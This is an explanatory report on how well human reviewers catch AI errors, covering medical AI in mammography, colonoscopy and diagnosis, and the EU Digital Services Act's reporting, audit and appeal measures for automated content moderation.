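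Hospitals should not treat such a course as proof that their doctors will catch errors. But the trial doesn't show that training is useless, because every doctor in it had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also compared good AI advice with bad, so it doesn't show whether doctors do better with AI than without it, or better than the AI alone.

Doctors may also be vulnerable to bad advice from any source. In another experiment, doctors were given the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A second human reviewer who sees the first one's conclusion may therefore be a poor safeguard.

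### Detection without AI after routine use

During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. Researchers usually measure success by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, Repici and colleagues found that AI raised the rate from 40.4% for doctors alone to 54.8%. Most of the gain came from adenomas smaller than a centimetre. Wang and colleagues made the same comparison among 1,058 patients and found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial followed patients to see whether fewer developed bowel cancer.

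Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who were used to AI assistance performed without it. At four Polish centres that had introduced the AI into routine work, they compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall persisted after adjustment for other differences.

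The study cannot establish why detection fell. The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software, but patients and centres were not assigned at random, and there was no comparison with centres that had never introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the kinds of patients, the season or the general trend in detection may also have changed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to tell whether any loss of skill lasts. The fall is large enough to justify a proper trial, such as one that introduces AI at different centres in random order and regularly tests every doctor without it.

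Even if AI caused the whole fall, patients overall could still benefit. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 9 to 14 points when it is on, as in the two trials, and doctors' own rate drops by 6 points when it is off. The gain outweighs the loss if doctors use AI in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different hospitals, but it suggests that the effect would do little harm at a centre that always has the AI running.

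The risk is greater for a hospital that depends on doctors as a backup. If the AI fails, patients may get worse care than they would have had before the hospital bought it. Even while the AI is running, doctors could have become less likely to find the adenomas it misses. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure this, although it matters more for oversight. A hospital could test it by showing doctors recorded procedures in which the AI missed an adenoma.

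### When the AI does better than doctors

In October 2026, *Science* published a study in which Microsoft researchers tested an AI system called MAI-DxO on simulated patients. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the method. The AI starts with a short summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to name the disease. A second program, which has the full case record, supplies the answers and makes up a realistic result if the record doesn't include a test. A third program scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

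The hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes detailed accounts of patients who puzzled their doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI was right on 83% of these cases and general physicians on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the physicians could use textbooks and the internet, and that the AI's investigations cost less.

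A fair criticism of the first comparison is that a general physician with a baffling patient would call a specialist. This applies less to the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 percentage points. A better reason for caution is that the patients were simulated, so the AI did not have to examine anybody or work out whether a frightened person had described their pain accurately. According to KSL, the researchers will next test how well the AI sorts patients in the waiting room of a Boston emergency department.

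The study compares AI alone with doctors alone. No doctor saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to accept it, so the results can't show whether a doctor's review would have improved or worsened the AI's diagnoses.

In a study published in *Science* in the spring of 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 76 emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, a difference of about nine patients. Because o1 dates from 2024, the result is little evidence of how today's models would compare.

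Still, we can use such results to work out how good a reviewer would need to be. If a system is right in 83% of cases, a doctor who wrongly changed 5% of its correct diagnoses would need to correct more than 24% of its wrong ones to avoid lowering overall accuracy.

Checking a diagnosis can be easier than thinking of it, so a doctor who can solve only 36% of these cases alone may still be able to check the AI's answer. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs whose condition worsened after treatment. The doctors suspected that the medication wasn't working, while the AI suggested that the patient's history of lupus was causing inflammation of the heart. A doctor who hadn't considered lupus could still look at the history and order tests for inflammation.

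Goh and colleagues tested how well doctors use suggestions from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and also scored the model working alone. They gave 50 doctors six difficult written cases. All the doctors could use conventional digital resources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. Experts scored the reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4.

| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 74% |
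| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

Doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as doctors without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. Both groups scored well below GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or rejected good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they tested neither explanation. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because models are much stronger and doctors have had more practice with them. The larger 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI suggests that the problem persists, since people with AI still did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

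Comparing this trial with the mammography results suggests one reason AI helps in some tasks and not in others. A radiologist can look at a spot that software marks on an image, but when a language model proposes a rare disease in confident prose, checking the proposal may take nearly as much work as diagnosing the patient from scratch. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes this hypothesis, which nobody has tested directly. If it is right, developers could make review more useful by having the AI name the one or two findings that would prove its diagnosis wrong.

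Some narrow tasks may be better done without a reviewer. In a trial with 900 people, an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. No specialist checked the images before the patient got the result. The trial compared the AI alone with a reference standard, so it supports using the system without a reviewer, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer would have made it more accurate.

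### Effects on patients

Of these studies, MASAI came closest to measuring an outcome that patients would notice, because it counted interval cancers. The colonoscopy trials counted adenomas, and the Microsoft study had no patients. In Lunde's count of American devices, only three had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission, which suggests that such outcomes are rarely measured.

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can sometimes remove it, but they need to act quickly. In one trial, four stroke centres introduced software in a staged rollout, in random order. The software looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and sent a message to the whole team. Among 243 patients whose clots doctors removed, treatment began about 11 minutes sooner with the software.

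The trial compared stroke teams with and without AI, and it was designed to detect a difference in time, not in how well patients recovered. Faster treatment very likely does patients some good. But the software probably helped by getting the right people to the scan quickly, and the trial doesn't show what happened when the software was wrong. A false alarm would delay a team by a few minutes, but if the software missed a real clot, the delay might be much longer. Recording what happened in both cases would have made the trial a test of oversight as well as speed, with little extra work.

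### What changes the result

More experienced radiologists catch more of an AI's wrong suggestions, at least when reading mammograms. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists caught about 20% of them and the most experienced caught about 46%. A study that recruits only senior specialists may therefore overestimate how many errors would be caught in a hospital where junior doctors do most of the reading. Hiring more experienced reviewers would not be enough by itself, because even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

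Whether doctors see the AI's output before or after making their own judgement probably matters too. PRAIM and ScreenTrustCAD both kept the AI's warnings from influencing the radiologist's first judgement. Eisemann and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women. But hiding the AI's output also prevents doctors from saving time on easy cases, and many hospitals want the software to save that time.

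None of these screening studies tested whether it matters if radiologists see the AI's assessment before or after their own first reading, so they can't show how much the order contributed to the results. Hospitals could test this cheaply by giving radiologists the same set of past mammograms and showing the AI's assessment first for a random half of them. The set would need to include cancers that the AI missed. Radiologists who expect an alert after a mistake may read less carefully the first time, which would do the most harm when the AI also misses the cancer and no alert appears.

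There is little evidence on the effect of displaying the AI's confidence. Vara's software in effect displays confidence by giving no result for examinations where its confidence is low, but PRAIM did not compare this with showing a score for every image. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that confidence scores made no significant difference on average. A score can help a doctor only if it is accurate and the doctor acts on it. One useful check is whether a doctor overrides outputs with low scores more often than others. If the override rate is about the same at every score, the doctor is probably ignoring the scores.

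Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM and replaced the underlying AI models three times. Such updates are realistic, but they mean the results are an average across several versions. The study offers some reassurance to a hospital buying the current version, but the hospital should measure its own radiologists' catch rate again after a major update, because the new version may make different mistakes.

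Time is the easiest of these factors for a hospital to control. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with an alert and 16 seconds on those tagged "normal". Reading times weren't randomly assigned, so the study can't show whether reading for longer made radiologists more accurate. But radiologists spent the extra time where careful reading was most likely to matter. About one in five accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 7,700 examinations tagged "normal".

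## What platforms must report about automated moderation in the EU

Large online platforms publish much more about the accuracy of their software than hospitals do, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it. Twice a year they report how well their automated moderation works, and they submit a record of almost every post or account they restrict to a public database. The accuracy figures measure the software's performance, and the appeal figures cover the platform's decisions as a whole, so neither shows how many of the software's mistakes moderators correct or how many new ones they make.

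### The duties

For automated moderation, the DSA relies mainly on disclosure and on users' right to complain. It doesn't require a person to check a post before the platform removes it. Content moderation mostly falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules.

| Article | What the platform must do | What this shows about moderators |
|---|---|---|
| 15(1)(e) | Report the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools | Nothing |
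| 17 | Give the user a statement of reasons, including any use of automation | Whether a person took part |
| 20 | Handle complaints free of charge, and not by automation alone | How many contested decisions the platform reversed |
| 21 | Engage with certified outside bodies that settle disputes | How often those bodies disagreed with the platform |
| 37 | Undergo a yearly independent audit | Depends on the auditor's tests |
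| 42 | Report moderators' numbers, languages and training, and the software's accuracy in each official EU language | Staffing, but not performance |

Articles 37 and 42 apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

When a platform removes a user's video, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to tell the user which rule the video broke, how to contest the decision, and whether software found the video or helped decide to remove it. The platform also sends this explanation, without personal data, to the European Commission's DSA Transparency Database.

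If a user complains, Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise the decision, so the platform can't rely on automation alone. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that nobody has to read every complaint, as long as qualified people supervise the complaint system. They note that the Act's preamble makes "systems" subject to human review. They argue that heavier workloads would probably lead moderators to rubber-stamp the software's decisions more often. They would rather have better-paid experts study representative samples and give full individual review to people who lose their accounts.

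There is a good practical argument for letting software alone examine complaints, but Article 20 is hard to read as allowing it. The ban on pure automation applies to the reasoned decision that each complainant receives, so a platform that had no person examine a complaint would seem to break it. The Commission's reporting templates have no line for the number of complaints a person read, so outsiders can't tell whether platforms have a person examine each one.

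### What the templates ask for

Platforms used to choose their own report formats, which made the reports hard to compare. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these formats with common spreadsheets for data from 1 July 2025 onwards. The largest platforms published their first reports in the new format by the end of February 2026. According to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the reports' categories now match those in the database, so anyone can check the reports against it.

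Platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system "for automatically removed content". The instruction is confusing because recall depends on the posts that the software should have removed but didn't. The template doesn't specify how a platform should find those posts, but it provides a text field for describing the method.

Platforms may also choose to include information on the accuracy of human reviewers in that text field. They must count the measures they took solely by automated means and those they took without automation. There is no row for cases where software flagged a post and a moderator confirmed the removal, although we could learn the most about human oversight from these cases. Readers have to estimate their number by subtraction.

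Platforms must also use another text field to report a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that went to forbidden content. This is the closest thing to outcome evidence in the templates. It reflects the combined work of software and moderators, but it also changes with what people upload and what the platform recommends to them.

### What the first reports contained

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first harmonised reports of eight social media platforms with the 630 million statements of reasons that those platforms sent to the database between July and December 2025. The table gives some of the overall figures that the platforms reported. The last column is calculated from the other three.

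| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most 1% |
| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 145% (impossible) |

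YouTube's first row is an extreme example of why accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. If its three figures describe the same items, about 10,800 in every million broke the rules, and the software caught 16 of them and wrongly flagged about three harmless items. Its accuracy was still 98.92%, the same as if it had never flagged anything, because about 989,000 of the items were harmless.

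The same reasoning produces the last column. Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall and v the share of items that broke the rules. For each item that broke the rules, the software makes an average of 1 − R mistakes by missing violations and R/P − R by flagging harmless items. All these mistakes together make up 1 − A of the items, so:

v = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

The results suggest that platforms tested their software on very different collections of items. A rate of about 1% is plausible for ordinary uploads but 96% is not, so TikTok probably scored its software mostly on content that somebody had already identified as breaking the rules.

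Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* supports this interpretation. According to TikTok, software acted on 93.8% of violating content before any human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions as accurate. These figures match its recall and precision. TikTok can count only the violations it knows about, so this version of recall would leave out violations that nobody noticed.

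Suppose software removes 938 forbidden videos, moderators find another 62, and 500 stay up unnoticed. Recall by this method is 93.8%, but the software has caught only 63% of the forbidden videos. If better moderators then found the other 500, the reported figure would fall to 63% even though moderation had improved, and a regulator who used it to judge human oversight would draw the wrong conclusion.

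YouTube may also use an unusual definition. Its recall is 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for advertisements, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two are comparable. The lower figure is not enough to conclude that YouTube's software misses 998 of every 1,000 violations. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items, because together they would imply that more than 100% of the items broke the rules. Snap replaced its February report with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April, so figures may also differ between versions.

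The figures by language are even less complete. Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy in all 24 official EU languages, but X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content. Country figures are a poor substitute in places like Belgium because they can hide a difference in accuracy between French and Dutch.

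Staffing figures are easier to supply but also contain errors. A platform counts a moderator under every language they speak at an upper-intermediate level or better, but only once in the total. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total, which is impossible under this rule. Even a correct count is only process evidence, and it doesn't show how many posts each moderator handles in a day.

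### Two accounts of the same decisions

The database and the reports should cover the same moderation actions, and for some platforms the counts nearly match. Facebook reported 172 million actions in which it removed or restricted content on its own initiative for breaking its rules, and sent the database 184 million statements about such actions. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 in the database. X reported 21 million and sent the database no statements about them.

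Some of the largest disagreements concern automation. X marked nearly all its statements as non-automated, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had usually acted on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. Pinterest described 99% of its decisions in the database as partly automated, while its report attributed far more of them to automation alone.

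To compare decisions that moderators reviewed with decisions that software made alone, researchers studying human oversight must be able to tell them apart. If X's labels are wrong, a study based on them would attribute software's work to moderators.

The mismatches don't show which account is right or why the two differ. Separate teams may have prepared them, or used different definitions. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) explains that platforms supply both sets of figures, so comparing them tests whether a platform's accounts are consistent, not whether they are true. To check whether they are true, researchers need the posts themselves. The DSA lets approved researchers request such data, but Tessa and colleagues report that platforms have often answered slowly and vaguely.

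Trujillo and colleagues covered only the first round of harmonised reports. The next round was due by the end of August 2026 under the European Commission's regulation, and platforms may have fixed some of the simpler errors by then, such as wrong country codes. Clearer definitions of recall and automation would probably have to come from the Commission.

### What appeals can show

In two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

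This is good evidence that the right to complain is worth having, but it doesn't mean that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong. People are more likely to complain when they believe the platform made a mistake, so contested decisions are probably wrong more often than average. Many users with good grounds never complain, perhaps because they don't expect it to work. Testing a platform's claimed error rate would also require a sample of uncontested decisions.

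Appeals mostly reveal wrongful removals. The DSA also lets someone who reported a post complain if the platform leaves it up, but if nobody reported the post, there is no decision to contest. A platform could therefore reduce complaints by removing less, which would leave more abuse online.

Changes in the reversal rate, the share of contested decisions that change on appeal, are hard to interpret too. The rate can rise because moderators make more mistakes or because the people handling complaints get better at recognising them. The templates also don't separate complaints about software's decisions from complaints about moderators' decisions, so readers can't tell from the rate which of the two makes more mistakes.

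Outside dispute bodies are more independent, but they handle very few cases and their decisions don't bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

Some of these rulings are also weak evidence that the platform was wrong. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that one of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, often ruled for the user when a platform sent no details of the case. YouTube sent no content, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. Another edition of the story includes YouTube's reply that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. Ruling for the user is a sensible way to treat a platform that won't cooperate, but anyone calculating an error rate should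 leave those cases out.

### What auditors have found

Independent auditors could go further than the public reports because they can see a platform's internal data. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues explain in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) that auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", describe their tests, and justify the size and selection of their samples. The rules let auditors test algorithms as well as check paperwork. An auditor could therefore take posts that moderators had reviewed and measure how often the moderators corrected the software, though Sekwenz and colleagues describe no rule that requires this.

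KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion, but only 6% of their opinions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% the year before. Content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions, with complaint handling under Article 20 among the worst. Platforms can hire KPMG for these audits, so it has an interest in how people judge them, but its counts come from published reports.

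An audit opinion is no substitute for looking at the data. X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any individual duty, and its overall opinion was negative only because the Commission had so many investigations open. Yet according to Trujillo and colleagues, X has sent the database statements only about illegal content since the database began, leaving out the much larger number of posts that broke X's own rules.

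Enforcement has mostly concerned matters other than reporting on automated moderation. By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three investigations had ended, one with a fine. The requests dealt mainly with risk assessments, recommendation systems, advertising and the protection of children. Platforms therefore have little reason yet to expect enforcement action for reporting a meaningless recall figure.

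### The missing measure

Suppose two platforms use the same software. The software automatically removes 8,000 posts on each platform, 200 of them wrongly, and sends another 2,000 doubtful posts to moderators. Half of the doubtful posts break the rules.

| | Careful moderators | Moderators who remove everything |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of automatic removals | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Permitted posts that moderators remove | 100 | 1,000 |
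| Forbidden posts that moderators leave up | 100 | 0 |
| Moderators' mistakes in total | 200 | 1,000 |

Suppose two platforms use the same software, which removes some posts by itself and sends doubtful ones to human moderators. Half of the doubtful posts break the rules. One platform's moderators judge 90% of the doubtful posts correctly, while the other's remove them all and make five times as many mistakes. Both platforms would report the same precision, because that figure covers only the posts that the software removed by itself. They could also report the same staffing and training.

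The second platform would probably receive more complaints. But it also removes more posts, and an outsider couldn't tell from the reports whether the complaints were about the software or the moderators. To calculate a catch rate, they would need the software's original output, the moderator's decision and the right answer for each post.

The Commission could close much of this gap by making the optional information on human reviewers compulsory and asking platforms to score the software and the moderators on the same random sample of reviewed posts. Both scores are needed because a moderator who is right 90% of the time may be correcting the software or merely agreeing with it. This would cost money, and smaller platforms might reasonably be exempt. But a large platform that already rechecks a sample of its moderators' decisions would need to do little more than record what the software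 proposed.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 gives the regulator, Ofcom, more discretion over what platforms disclose. Each year Ofcom tells the largest services what to include in their transparency reports, so it could probably ask how moderators affect accuracy without a change in the law. But Britain has no public database of individual decisions like the EU's, so outsiders have less to check the reports against.

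Ofcom's code of practice on illegal content also recommends that large services, and smaller ones with several serious risks, set targets for the speed and accuracy of their moderation decisions and monitor whether they meet them. These targets cover decisions by both moderators and software, so they come closer than the EU's accuracy indicators to measuring how the two perform together. But each service chooses its own targets, and meeting an overall accuracy target doesn't show whether the result is due to the moderators or the software.

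## Testing moderation quality with audits and appeals

Logs can record what a platform's software proposed and what its moderators decided. To find out which was right, the platform needs an audit, in which trained people judge a random sample of posts again. Appeals take less work because users find the mistakes themselves, but they give only a minimum count of mistakes.

### Drawing and judging the sample

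The auditor should sample separately from posts that the software removed by itself, posts that it flagged and a moderator removed, posts that it flagged and a moderator left up, and posts that nobody touched. Suppose the software flags 10,000 posts, and moderators remove 8,000 and leave up 2,000. The auditor samples both piles and finds that 10% of the removed posts were permitted and 40% of those left up broke the rules. Scaled up, the results are:

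| | Broke the rules | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators removed | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Moderators left up | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The software wrongly flagged 2,000 posts, and moderators left up 1,200 of them, a catch rate of 60%. They also left up 800 of the 8,000 rightly flagged posts, a false override rate of 10%. Review therefore reduced mistakes from 2,000 to 1,600. An auditor who looked only at removed posts would find the 800 wrongful removals but could not calculate either rate.

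*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows why the people who judge the sample should not see the software's label. Its 410 participants labelled the themes in quotes from community discussions in New York and Boston. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some participants saw labels suggested by a language model, and they adopted so many of them that the model scored significantly higher against their answers than against those of people who worked unaided. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. Spotting hate speech is a different task, but it also requires interpretation, so an audit panel that saw the software's labels would probably overstate its accuracy in the same way.

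The auditor should also measure how much the panel members agree. The percentage of matching decisions is misleading when violations are rare, because two people who each marked 5% of posts as hate speech at random would still agree on about 90% of posts. In their work on platform audits, Sekwenz and colleagues recommend measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

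They also point out that judges need context. A reply such as "yes, let's do that" looks harmless until one reads the antisemitic post above it. The platform should therefore save the whole conversation when it makes its decision. In research they cite, about 2% of posts became unavailable each month, and those posts were probably more likely than others to have broken the rules.

### Why recall needs the untouched posts

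A sample of removed posts is enough to estimate precision. Estimating recall also requires looking for forbidden posts among those that nobody touched.

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts for hate speech in a month and leaves 20 million up, and a panel reviews a sample of each. Of 1,000 removed posts, 950 broke the rules, so about 95,000 removals were correct. Of 20,000 posts left up, 20 broke the rules, which suggests that the platform missed about 20,000 posts in total. Recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed, is then 95,000 out of 115,000, or 83%. But the estimate of missed posts depends on just 20 examples, so the true recall could easily be anywhere from 76% to 89%, even though the panel read 20,000 of the posts left up.

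*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) proposes a way to reduce this work. A classifier first sorts the untouched posts into groups by how likely they are to break the rules. The panel judges a small pilot sample from each group, then reads more from the groups whose size and pilot results leave the most uncertainty. The auditor weights each group's result by the group's size. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but can't bias the result, because people judge every post in the sample.

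In a test on 1.7 million news-site comments that people had already labelled, a simple keyword filter removed 57,000 comments and caught only 33% of the toxic ones. The best version of the method being tested needed about half as many labels as a simple random sample to estimate how many toxic comments remained.

In that test, 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic. A simple random sample of about 2,250 comments is enough to estimate a share of that size to within a fifth of its value. If only one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, the same precision requires about 96,000 posts. Estimates for small platforms and less common languages will often have a wide margin of error.

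Some platforms already sample in this way. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Snapchat's first risk assessment described daily random samples and a 5% margin of error. If that means five percentage points, it is far too wide to measure violations that occur in one post in 1,000. YouTube had people check random samples of videos for violations that its systems had missed, but did not publish the sample size. LinkedIn regularly checked samples to estimate the precision of its automated moderation, but precision doesn't measure how many violations the software missed.

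### When the judges share the moderators' mistakes

Platforms rely on moderators to catch the software's mistakes, and they usually ask experienced moderators to decide what counts as a mistake. Suppose a platform wrongly trains its moderators to treat a word some minority groups use about themselves as always a slur. Software trained on moderators' past decisions flags a post containing the word, a moderator removes it, and an audit panel of experienced moderators agrees. The audit would find perfect precision, and a larger sample would reduce the margin of error without correcting the result.

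An internal audit measures whether moderators apply the rules as the platform understands them. To check whether that understanding is reasonable, the platform could ask outsiders who know the language and the community to judge some of the same posts. If the outsiders disagree with the audit panel much more than the panel's members disagree with each other, the platform should examine its rules or training before blaming individual moderators.

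### What successful appeals prove

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows that appeals can prove that a platform missed its target, even though the reversal rate is a poor estimate of how often the platform is wrong. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison all work for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Their paper is theoretical and contains no results from any platform.

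Let D be the number of posts that the software removed, F the number it removed wrongly, and R the number that the platform restored after an appeal. "Wrongly" here means against the platform's own rules. If each reversal is genuine, the platform looked at the same evidence under the same rules and concluded that the removal was a mistake. Every restored post is then one of the wrongful removals, and counting each post only once gives:

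R ≤ F

R can never rise above F, no matter who appeals. If only angry or well-informed users complain, the platform will restore fewer of the wrongly removed posts, and R will be further below F.

Some reversals may not mean that the removal was wrong, perhaps because the user supplied new evidence or the platform restored the post as a goodwill gesture. If ε is the share of the R reversals that fall into this group, at least (1 − ε)R removals were wrongful. The platform has missed its target if (1 − ε)R/D exceeds the maximum error rate it promised.

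Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that promises an error rate of at most 3%, removes 1,000,000 posts, and restores 47,000 on appeal. By restoring them, the platform has conceded that at least 4.7% of its removals were wrong. The target allows at most 30,000 wrongful removals, so the platform could have met it only if at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2%) were not genuine corrections. Anyone who doubts that the platform missed its target can ask whether it really restored that many posts it had been right to remove.

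The check also works before all the appeals have arrived, because a partial count is still a minimum. In this example, the platform would pass the limit of 30,000 reversals after handling about 64% of the successful appeals. If 150,000 appeals were going to succeed, it would pass the limit after handling 20% of them.

The reversals must come from the same set of removals as D. If a platform removes far fewer posts this month but is still handling appeals about last month's, dividing this month's reversals by this month's removals could make it appear to have missed a target it met. Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely explanation when the check first suggests a missed target.

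They apply the check to automated removals, but a platform could also apply it to removals that a moderator confirmed. If users won back 4.7% of those posts, moderators had wrongly confirmed at least 4.7% of them. The platform could not conclude that moderators did worse than software whose removals were reversed 3% of the time, because users may have been more willing to appeal the moderators' decisions.

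### A ceiling on recall

User reports set a similar limit on recall. Suppose a platform leaves a post up, a user reports it, and the platform removes it after looking at the same evidence under the same rules. That is a confirmed miss. Let C be the number of confirmed misses and T the number of correct removals. The platform missed at least C posts, so:

recall ≤ T / (T + C)

Nobody knows the exact number of correct removals, T, but it can't exceed the total number of removals. With 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, recall is at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.72%. If all 47,000 reversals in the earlier example were genuine, at most 953,000 removals were correct, and recall is at most 87.19%. Even if every removal was correct, recall could reach 95% only if at least about 62% of the confirmed misses were not genuine.

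This result is easier to get wrong than the one for appeals, because the count of removals must include such posts removed by any method the platform uses. If a separate system had correctly removed another 2,000,000, the ceiling would be about 95.5%, and the platform could have met its target after all.

### When appeals can't help

A platform that passes these checks may still make many mistakes. If it wrongly removes 200,000 of 1,000,000 posts but restores only 10,000, the check shows an error rate of at least 1%, while the true rate is 20%. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can never exceed a 3% target, so the check can't reveal a failure. Agarwal and colleagues would report such a result as "uninformative" rather than a pass. Groups that seldom appeal also get less protection from the check.

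A platform can appear more accurate by granting fewer appeals. If it rejected half of the 47,000 appeals that deserved to succeed, its conceded error rate would fall from 4.7% to 2.35%, below the 3% target, but another 23,500 users would not get their posts back. An auditor should recheck a sample of rejected appeals whenever the number of reversals falls sharply.

If a platform defines accuracy as the share of removals that nobody overturned on appeal, appeals can't provide an independent check on the figure, because both come from the same records. The DSA doesn't rule out this definition.

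The law also does not require platforms to declare a target in advance, so a platform can avoid missing one by never setting it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that platforms publish their internal targets, the removals those targets cover, and the reasons for any change. Otherwise a platform could choose a target too easy to miss. Ofcom's code recommends accuracy targets for large services in Britain, and these would suit this check well if services had to publish them.

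Comparing reversals with an audit instead of a target is useful for checking the audit but not for judging moderation. Suppose the audit gives an upper limit of 20,000 wrongful removals with 97.5% confidence, and the platform then makes 25,000 genuine reversals. At least 25,000 removals were therefore wrongful, so the audit's limit was too low. A sound audit would set the limit too low at most 2.5% of the time, so the likely explanation is a faulty audit or mismatched records. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures this correctly, its upper limit rises too, so the comparison would probably not reveal the decline.

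The authors' employer stands to benefit from checks that a platform can run on its own records without giving outsiders access to posts. But the proof is short enough for anyone to verify, and published targets would make it easier to tell when Meta misses one. The practical weakness is that the platform controls the records, so an independent auditor would still have to confirm that they are complete.

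### Decisions by outside dispute bodies

Reviewers at outside dispute bodies don't share the platform's training, so they are a useful check on how it interprets its own rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers just over 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform supplied no content and the centre ruled for the user by default. Users won 88% of all the decisions, including those defaults. The table covers the main types of dispute in which the centre saw the content.

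| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

These percentages are not error rates either, because they depend on who brings the cases. In nearly half of the decisions where the centre saw the content, the complaint was about alleged hate speech that the platform had left up. Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* reports that campaign groups submitted large batches of such complaints. Groups with experience of hate speech may choose clear violations, which would raise the share of decisions overturned. The centre overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave up alleged hate speech and 58% of YouTube's, but the gap could reflect which posts the groups chose to contest.

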